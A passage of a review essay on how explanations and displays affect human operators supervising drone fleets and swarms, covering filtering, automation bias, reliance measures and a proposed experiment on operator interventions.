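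Longer explanations can also do harm. In two of Winikoff's six scenarios, people who received the full explanation were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Oddly, these were also the two scenarios in which participants who compared the explanations side by side preferred the full one. Asking operators how much detail they want may therefore be a poor way to set a filter.

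### Two experiments with delivery drones

*Human-agent Explainability*, by Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, describes the first test of HAExA, held in 2020 with 27 technology students. Eleven watched the drones without explanations, eight received every explanation and eight received only the explanations that passed a static filter. The students then rated statements on a five-point scale.

Students given explanations of either kind gave a median rating of 4 to "watching once was enough to understand it", compared with 2 for students without explanations ($p = 0.029$). They also rated their understanding higher, at 4 compared with 3 ($p = 0.018$).

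The case for filtering was weaker. After a video with ten drones and 16 packages, students who had received unfiltered explanations agreed more than those with filtered ones that there were too many details (3.5 compared with 2.5, $p = 0.044$). They also tended to agree more that one viewing was enough (4 compared with 3, $p = 0.058$). Filtering reduced the feeling of overload, but if anything the students with filtered explanations felt less sure that they had understood. Mualla and colleagues nevertheless concluded that filtering leads to better understanding when there is too much detail.

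The 2021 experiment divided its 90 participants into three groups of 30, all of whom received filtered explanations. These are some of the average ratings, where 5 is the highest:

| Statement or question | Static filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter with contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the tool helped them understand how it works | 3.13 | 3.87 | 4.33 |
| Their own understanding | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.23 |
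| The last video's explanation had enough detail | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Ten drones were not overwhelming | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
| Confidence in the tool | 2.83 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| The tool is reliable | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.30 |

The group with adaptive filtering and contrastive explanations scored better than the static-filter group on all six items about understanding, detail and overload for which the researchers compared the groups in pairs. The gap was 1.2 points ($p < 0.001$) on how well the tool helped. Adaptive filtering alone scored better than static filtering on three of the six items. The differences in confidence and reliability were not significant.

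Adding contrastive explanations to the adaptive filter made no significant difference on any item. On the item about how well the tool helped, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to 1.08, so the explanations could have had no effect or raised the score by about a point. The experiment didn't test contrastive explanations with a static filter.

The participants also guessed how many packages the drones had delivered in all the videos and how many problems there had been.

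| | True number | Static filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter with contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 30 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Problems | 12 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

Mualla and colleagues do not report a significance test for these guesses, but their published errors allow a rough one. The static-filter group differs from the contrastive group by more than four standard errors on both questions, while the two adaptive groups differ by less than two. So the better-filtered explanations probably helped people notice events. Only three of the 12 problems happened outside the busiest video, which had ten drones flying. The static-filter group guessed about three on average, so these viewers may have missed nearly everything that went wrong in that video.

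It is less clear what the contrastive group saw on the screen. *Explainable Agents as Static Web Pages* (Mualla, Kampik and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstration version of the simulation. Its basic mode is a table of what every drone is doing. Its adaptive mode summarizes the important information and shows an alert when a drone gets into trouble. In the contrastive mode, an alert gives the drone's action and the reason for it but not what the drone might have done instead, which the reader is supposed to infer. If the 90 participants saw these modes, the contrastive group never read an explicit contrast, and the static-filter group may have had a less convenient layout as well as a cruder filter.

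The bigger limitation is that nobody supervised anything. Volunteers, some of them from the researchers' own networks, watched videos online and filled in a questionnaire. They could not redirect a drone or ask it a question, and missing a warning had no consequences. Most of the questions were about "the simulation tool", so a high rating may mean that the person understood the display and not the drones' decisions. Counting problems is a more objective test, but someone can count eight problems without knowing the cause of any. (Researchers have also compared minimal and detailed explanations in drone search.)

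Even with the best system, viewers' average rating for "not overwhelming" was 2.63, below the neutral 3, so on balance they still found ten drones too many to follow.

### When minor messages add up

Neither experiment tested whether the discarded messages mattered. A filter that evaluates each message separately can fail badly when many minor events together cause a major one.

Suppose 40 drones are searching an area and passing messages from neighbor to neighbor. Within a few minutes, 12 of them leave to charge. The rest are too far apart, so the network splits and the search stops. HAExA treats going to charge as a normal situation, so each of the 12 drones' explanations for leaving might have priority 1. A static filter with a threshold of 3 would discard them all, even if there were 1,200. The operator would see that some drones had lost contact but not that too many had left at once.

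A count would help a lot here, because "12 of 40 drones are charging" takes a second or two to read, and an operator who sees it next to the lost connections may well guess what happened. HAExA could include such a message, since its assistant can combine reports from many drones and add information that no single drone has. But its rules don't specify how the assistant would determine that charging caused the split, and the timing may be a coincidence. Engineers could check by simulating the mission again with the drones charging in turns.

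In *A Decentralized Multilevel Agent Based Explainable Model for Fleet Management* (2022), Tchappi, Mboula and colleagues propose combining explanations level by level, from single drones up to the whole fleet, according to what the user wants. They tried the method in a small scenario. Combining messages near the drones could also save bandwidth, since fewer would have to reach the operator.

However, information can disappear at every level. Suppose 100 drones are split into ten groups of ten, and three drones in each group are low on battery. If each group passes on only its most common report, all ten will report that they are searching normally. The operator will read that the whole fleet is fine, although 30 drones are about to drop out. If the groups passed on totals instead, the operator would see "70 searching, 30 low on battery".

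Another way to cut explanations down is to adapt them to the reader, which HAExA's designers left for later. In *Parametric User Abstractions for Controllable and Adaptive Explanation in Human–Robot Interaction*, Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic describe each user by a set of adjustable values, including their preferences about explanations. Such a profile could help a system decide how much to show a busy commander or a curious developer, but it can't identify which of 200 minor events made the search fail.

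In a true swarm, even a perfect summary of the robots' reasons may not explain the result. If 40 robots each report that they took route A because its trail was stronger, a program can shorten this to "all 40 robots took route A because its trail was stronger", which is true and loses almost nothing. But neither the summary nor any single report explains how the trail on A became stronger. To explain that, software would have to connect the reports, using the order in which the robots passed and the rule that links one robot's passage to the next.

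Some causes never reach the filter. For example, a robot with a slowly weakening motor could gradually hold back its neighbors and then the rest of the swarm. If no robot's beliefs or intentions change enough in one update to cross the threshold, no robot will generate an explanation. The whole swarm could stop while the operator's message list stayed empty, as it would if everything were going well.

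## Do explanations help operators notice when the swarm is wrong?

Some messages that reach an operator are false. A drone's software might classify a ball as a person, report that it has found someone and send the drone after the ball. People who supervise machines often accept mistakes like this even when the screen shows evidence against them, a tendency human-factors researchers call automation bias. An explanation could help by giving the operator something to check, but it could also make the mistake more convincing.

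Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed people recordings of drones that made mistakes and explained their decisions. They concluded that explanations worsened automation bias. Their results show that people accepted the drones' mistakes, but not that the explanations caused this.

### Four drones and five recorded missions

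The researchers used DroneResponse, an interface for emergency searches. A map shows four drones, each in its own color, and a panel beside it shows each drone's status and video. When a drone changes its behavior by itself, a pop-up next to it on the map shows what happened and how the drone responded, for example that it is flying lower and slower because of mist. A larger box can also show the change in speed and altitude and the video frames that led to the decision.

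When 26 students tried an earlier version, 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore decided to show the large box only when a drone's confidence was below a threshold. This reduces reading, but operators have the least to check when a drone is wrong but its confidence is above the threshold.

They then recorded five simulated missions of about 90 seconds each.

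| Mission | What the drones reported | What was really there | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | No person | Minimal |
| 2 | Mist | Mist | Minimal |
| 3 | Mist and a person | A person but no mist | Minimal |
| 4 | Mist and a person | A person but no mist | Detailed |
| 5 | A mechanical failure and a change of route | Both | Detailed |

Seventy-eight crowd workers with no experience operating drones each watched one of five missions, and seven people with one to five years of drone experience watched all five. The recording froze after a drone explained its behavior, and the viewers described what was happening and answered questions about it. They could not redirect or take control of a drone.

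Every worker who saw mission 2 understood what the drone had done and why. Workers had more trouble understanding two events that happened at once. In mission 3, which gave minimal explanations, 64% understood both events, compared with 48% in mission 4, which gave detailed ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend leaving out operational details when several events happen together.

That is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is thin. Seventy-eight workers spread over five missions is about 16 per mission, so the gap amounts to two or three people. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 17 percentage points, which is slightly more than the difference itself. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did not report a significance test. They also threw out 31 workers' responses for being vague or irrelevant, and someone who had not followed the mission might well write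 something vague. (The exclusions they list would leave 75 workers, not 78.)

Mission 5 also had detailed explanations, and 70% of the workers understood both of its events, more than in the mission with minimal explanations. But it differed in other ways, since both reports were true and a blinking icon drew attention to the drone that needed help. All but one of the experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken control.

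The workers also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The median was 86.0 with minimal explanations in mission 3 and 84.5 with detailed ones in mission 4, so the extra detail did not seem to make the task feel harder. The two missions with a single event had lower medians, 66.0 and 72.5, which suggests that having two events to follow probably mattered more than the length of the explanations. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

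Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also suggest limiting an explanation to four pieces of information, because participants correctly reported four details on average. However, participants may have been able to use more or fewer details during the video than they reported afterward.

### Did the explanations make people more trusting?

The workers answered multiple-choice questions about the mission, such as what had triggered the drone's decision and how its speed had changed. They got 23% right in mission 1, where the drone was wrong, and 62.5% in mission 2, where it was right. Experience did not help much, as five of the seven experts wrongly accepted that there was a person in mission 1.

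In mission 3, six of the seven experts could describe what both drones were doing, but only two noticed that one of them was reacting to mist that wasn't there. So an operator can understand an explanation and still not notice that it is false. These experts would have scored well on a test that measured only whether people understood the drones.

To find out whether explanations worsen automation bias, researchers need to compare how often people accept the same mistake with and without one:

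$$\text{effect} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong, explained}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong, unexplained})$$

Every mission in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study had an explanation, so they measured how often operators accepted a mistake with an explanation but not how often they would have accepted it without one. In mission 1, 5 of the 7 experts (71%) accepted the mistake. If 6 of 7 similar experts had accepted it without an explanation, the explanation would have reduced the bias.

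Comparing missions 1 and 2 does not solve this, because they differ in more than whether the drone was right. In one the viewer had to judge a small object on the ground, and in the other the weather. Ten of the 15 comments from workers about trouble recognizing things in the video concerned mission 1. About 81% of the workers in that mission looked at the video or said they wanted to. Some of them may have checked the drone's report and been unable to tell whether it was right, which is a different problem from trusting it too much.

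The scoring alone would also produce a gap. Someone who believes every report will correctly answer "mist" in mission 2 and wrongly answer "a person" in mission 1. Their trust is the same in both missions, and it might have been just as high without any explanation.

Missions 3 and 4 make a fairer comparison because they had the same kinds of events and the same kind of mistake. Workers answered 39.5% of the questions correctly with minimal explanations and 32% with detailed ones. That fits the idea that more explanation makes people less critical, but a gap of 7.5 percentage points between such small groups could easily be due to chance. Both groups also received explanations, so the comparison can't show whether workers would have done better with none.

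Agrawal and Cleland-Huang cite earlier psychological research that found explanations increase trust in a system whether or not it is right. Their claim may therefore be true, but testing it requires a comparison group that gets no explanation.

### Tests that included a group without explanations

In May 2023, eight men involved in Danish emergency services or drone work, including five from the Danish Emergency Management Agency, took part in an online test. They watched five simulated drones search for a missing person and decided whether each object a drone reported was worth inspecting. In half the sessions, the alerts came with an explanation that gave the object's type, its colors and a confidence percentage.

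The eight men handled alerts about as quickly with explanations (3.7 seconds per alert) as without them (3.8 seconds). Their workload was a little lower with explanations (48.5 compared with 54.2, $p = 0.063$), but if anything, they wrongly dismissed more of the objects that deserved a look ($p = 0.052$). All eight still preferred to have the explanations. Had the study collected only opinions, which make up most of the ratings of HAExA, the explanations would have looked like a clear success.

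Some of the men misread the confidence percentage, which likely contributed to the errors. The percentage was the software's confidence in the type of object, but these men treated it as the chance that the object was related to the missing person. The test had eight people and used different pictures in each session, so the difference in errors might not appear in a larger test.

The best measurements of misplaced trust come from a study of software that detects cyberattacks on drones, which did not examine swarm behavior. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, checked 20 of the software's alerts after the event. The software's verdict was right for 14 alerts and wrong for six. The researchers deliberately included wrong verdicts with high confidence scores and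 right verdicts with low ones, so nobody could do well just by following the score.

A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard, which showed how much each measurement had contributed, what would have changed the verdict, and so on. The rest could ask a language model about the same evidence. The researchers recorded each person's decision before and after using the interface, which let them calculate two measures of appropriate reliance. The first concerns alerts for which the person was wrong at first and the software was right:

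$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{times the person was wrong at first and the software was right}}$$

The second concerns the opposite case:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{times the person kept the right answer}}{\text{times the person was right at first and the software was wrong}}$$

RAIR stands for relative positive AI reliance and RSR for relative positive self-reliance. Ideally, both would be 1.

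| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

When the software's verdict was wrong, people who could question the language model stuck with their own correct answer only 11% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had no explanation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suspected this kind of harm. Yet both kinds of explanation also made people more accurate overall, because the software was usually right. Someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70%, almost exactly the language-model group's score.

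The dashboard may have done better than its RSR suggests. If every decision was a simple yes or no to the verdict, the agreement and accuracy figures together show how often each group accepted right and wrong verdicts:

| Verdict | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 70% | 70% | 80% |

By this calculation, the dashboard helped people accept right verdicts without making them accept more wrong ones. Its RSR was low, so for this to be true, some people must have used the dashboard to reject wrong verdicts they had initially accepted. Explanations are supposed to produce these corrections, but RSR doesn't count them. A test should therefore report how often people end up accepting wrong verdicts, as well as how often they change their minds.

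The groups are small, and the published test statistics for reliance look too large for 57 people, given the averages and spreads. In a rough check, the drop in RSR from 0.57 to 0.11 is nearly four standard errors, but the difference between the dashboard and the language model is only about one and a half. So there is fairly good evidence that the language model encourages more blind agreement than no explanation does, but only weak evidence that it encourages more than a dashboard does.

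Participants rated the language model slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 versus 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model's fluent answers made it easier to accept the software's verdicts without checking the evidence. Similarly, participants in Zhang and colleagues' tests could not reliably spot hallucinated explanations. Nguyen and colleagues recommend making people check the evidence before they confirm a verdict, for example by comparing the answer with a graph. An operator directing a search would have less time for this than someone reviewing alerts afterward.

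### When a swarm makes the wrong choice

None of those mistakes came from a group of robots acting together. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree and colleagues studied a task in which a whole swarm could go wrong. Each operator supervised four swarms of 200 simulated drones, and each swarm had to find the best of several sites and move there, much as honeybees choose a new nest. The drones explored, returned to a hub and recruited others to the sites they favored. The choice emerged from this process, and no single drone made it for the group. A swarm committed to a site when 30% of its drones supported it, and moved there when support reached 50%.

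Operators could ask more drones to investigate a site, tell a swarm to abandon one, or make the final decision once a site had 30% support. Half of the 56 operators saw every drone on the map. The others saw only icons that summarized how many drones were in each state and how much support each site had.

Roundtree and colleagues asked operators a question once a minute to test their situation awareness. Some questions were about what was visible, such as which swarms were investigating a site, and others were about what it meant or what would happen next, such as whether support for a site would decrease. They also ran the swarms without an operator, which shows how much the operators contributed.

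| Measure | Every drone shown | Summary icons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers about what was visible | 59% | 92% |
| Right answers about what it meant | 72% | 88% |
| Right answers about what came next | 65% | 90% |
| Best site chosen by the swarm alone | 74% | 75% |
| Best site chosen with an operator | 75% | 88% |

The last two rows come closest to answering whether operators correct a swarm's mistakes. With the icons, wrong choices fell from about 25% to 12%, so the operators roughly halved them. Operators who saw every drone sped the swarms up, from 4.8 minutes per decision to 4.3, but barely improved their choices. (The article calls even this small improvement highly significant, but its test seems to compare single decisions with averages over whole simulations.)

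The operators with icons had better awareness even though they reported higher mental demand, although their overall workload was slightly lower. The two groups came from different universities and used different software, so the display may not account for the whole difference between them.

Neither display gave reasons, which might have helped with one problem. When a swarm moved to a new site, a few drones sometimes got left behind. Commands reached drones only at the hub, so the stragglers did not receive the operator's command to abandon a site. They kept exploring it, and the display kept showing some support for it. Some operators sent the command again, although once was enough, and Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the leftover support confused them.

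One suggestion is to show zero support as soon as the operator gives the command. This would probably stop the repeated commands, but only by hiding drones that are really there. The display could instead say that four drones missed the command and will not affect the decision, which is true and enough for the operator to leave the swarm alone.

*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody et al., 2020) added results from the same people using a second decision method. With this method, the drones could explore and assess sites, but the operator had to build agreement among them. Operators who saw every drone answered 80% of questions about what was visible correctly, up from 59% with the first method. People may look more carefully when they have to make the decision themselves. If so, operators could be more likely to miss the mistakes of a highly autonomous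 swarm. But these operators always used the second method last, so they may have improved through practice.

With the icons, the share of correct predictions about what would come next fell from 90% to 77% when the operator had to lead the decision. Practice can't explain this drop. A swarm that makes its own decisions may be easier to predict because it keeps heading for the same goal. Roundtree and colleagues concluded that no combination of display and decision method was best at everything.

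They also describe an earlier experiment on how much operators should intervene in a group of robots choosing a site. The groups did best with little intervention when the robots' information was reliable, and with a lot when it was inaccurate or incomplete. Counting interventions therefore doesn't show whether an explanation has helped. A good explanation should make operators intervene more when the swarm is going wrong and less when it isn't.

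### Predictions as a kind of explanation

To decide whether to step in, an operator needs to know what will happen if they don't. Formal models are mathematical descriptions of a system. Engineers often use them during design and testing to make sure that the system's parts behave acceptably even in unexpected circumstances. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues use these models during the mission instead.

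*The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance* (2024) describes an experiment in which 60 people used a simulated drone swarm to deliver parcels. They could add drones, which raised the cost of the mission, or remove them. In one of two conditions, operators saw an estimate of how long the deliveries would take with the current number of drones. The researchers measured time taken, drones used, tasks completed and overall cost. The predictions improved performance without significantly changing workload or how usable people found the system.

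This is good evidence that the answer to a what-if question can improve an operator's decisions. It also avoids a weakness of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, because some operators had no predictions and all of them could act. But the reported measures cover how efficiently people used the drones, not whether they would have noticed a bad estimate, for example if strong wind had made every delivery slower than the model assumed.

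Predictions can also make up for late information. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which delays on the radio link made a swarm harder to control. When the display showed where each robot would probably be in 20 seconds, operators with the delay did as well as those without it.

Other aids help with planning rather than spotting mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that their system, which redirected the robot fetching water, cut non-experts' planning time from 101 seconds to 48. Participants' average workload rating fell from 2.6 to 2.3. A person could benefit from this help without learning why the robots acted as they did.

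### Which of these tests involved emergent behavior?

Only Roundtree and colleagues' experiments clearly did, and they compared displays and decision methods, not explanations.

| Test | What people watched or supervised | Emergent behavior | Comparison without explanations | Could people intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Cleland-Huang | Four drones with individual reasons | No | No | No |
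| Danish alert test | Five drones on routes drawn in advance | No | Yes | Only by requesting an inspection |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Alerts about cyberattacks | No | Yes | No |
| *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance* | A drone fleet delivering parcels | Not the subject of the test | Yes, without predictions | Yes |
| Roundtree and colleagues, both experiments | Four swarms choosing sites | Yes | Neither display gave reasons | Yes |

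In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's title, "swarm" means several drones that each follow their own set of states, such as searching or tracking. An air-traffic control service coordinates them when necessary. If one of these drones reports a person who isn't there, the operator can check that drone's video. Explanations of emergent behavior are harder to check because no single drone's video shows why half the swarm has stopped. The results on automation bias might therefore underestimate the problem for true swarms, but nobody has measured it.

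### An experiment on intervention

To test whether explanations improve operators' interventions, researchers need a swarm that sometimes goes wrong as a group and operators who can correct it. Suppose 40 simulated drones are searching a town and half of them stop. In some runs, they have landed to make way for an aircraft, so the operator should leave them alone. In others, the network has split because too many drones left to charge, so the operator should move the rest closer together. Because the researchers choose the cause in each run, they know the right response, and they can simulate the run many times beforehand to check that the intervention helps.

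Three groups of operators would see the same runs. The first would have only the map. The second would also get a message with facts, such as how many drones had stopped and where. The third would get a message of the same length that gave the cause. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether giving the cause had helped or whether any message would have drawn attention to the stopped drones.

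The main result would be how often the operators intervened when they should have and when they shouldn't have. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure called sensitivity, or $d'$:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit is an intervention that was needed, and a false alarm is one that wasn't. These invented figures show why both rates matter:

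| Group | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 60% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Explanation that helps people tell the cases apart | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Explanation that only makes people nervous | 80% | 63% | 0.5 |

Both explanations raise the hit rate by 20 points, but only one of them helps the operator judge the situation.

In some runs, the third group's explanation should be false. For example, operators might be told that the drones are waiting for an aircraft when the network has split. The two terms of the automation-bias formula would then be the rates at which this group and the map-only group fail to step in during these runs. The screen should show evidence against the explanation, such as clear airspace or broken links on the map. Otherwise, it would be reasonable for operators to believe the explanation, and the test would be a poor measure of bias.

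False explanations should also be fairly rare in a test. Nguyen and colleagues' software was wrong on six of 20 alerts, which is frequent enough to put an attentive person on guard. Several pilots told Parnell and colleagues that their trust came from experience with the aircraft, so operators should first spend some time with a swarm whose explanations are correct. A mistake after 30 correct explanations is a harder and more realistic test than one in the first 90 seconds.

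An operator who intervenes in the right run can still do the wrong thing or act at a bad moment. The researchers could therefore restart the simulation many times from the moment of each decision, with and without the operator's command, and compare how much of the town the drones search. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (2023) makes a simpler comparison, using the score of a fully autonomous run as the baseline. The score is the number of targets classified per minute multiplied by the accuracy. Using it for a rescue would be risky, because eight classifications a minute at 70% accuracy score higher than six at 90%.

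Asking operators questions during the mission could show why an explanation helped. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) derives such questions by starting with the operator's goal, then identifying the decisions it involves and the information each decision requires. For a swarm that has to reach a target, this information includes the robots' positions, how many are near the target and how much time is left. In the search, the researchers could ask whether the two halves of the swarm were still in contact. But that question might alert the operator to the split, so they should ask it in runs that aren't used to measure intervention.

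A moderately sized experiment would be enough. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of needed interventions that operators make, researchers would need about 90 independent decisions per group. If each operator made ten decisions, and each person's decisions were slightly correlated (0.1), that would take about 18 operators per group, or 54 in all. Finding that many professional drone operators would be difficult, but the first rounds could use trained students, and a smaller group of professionals could test whether the results carry over.
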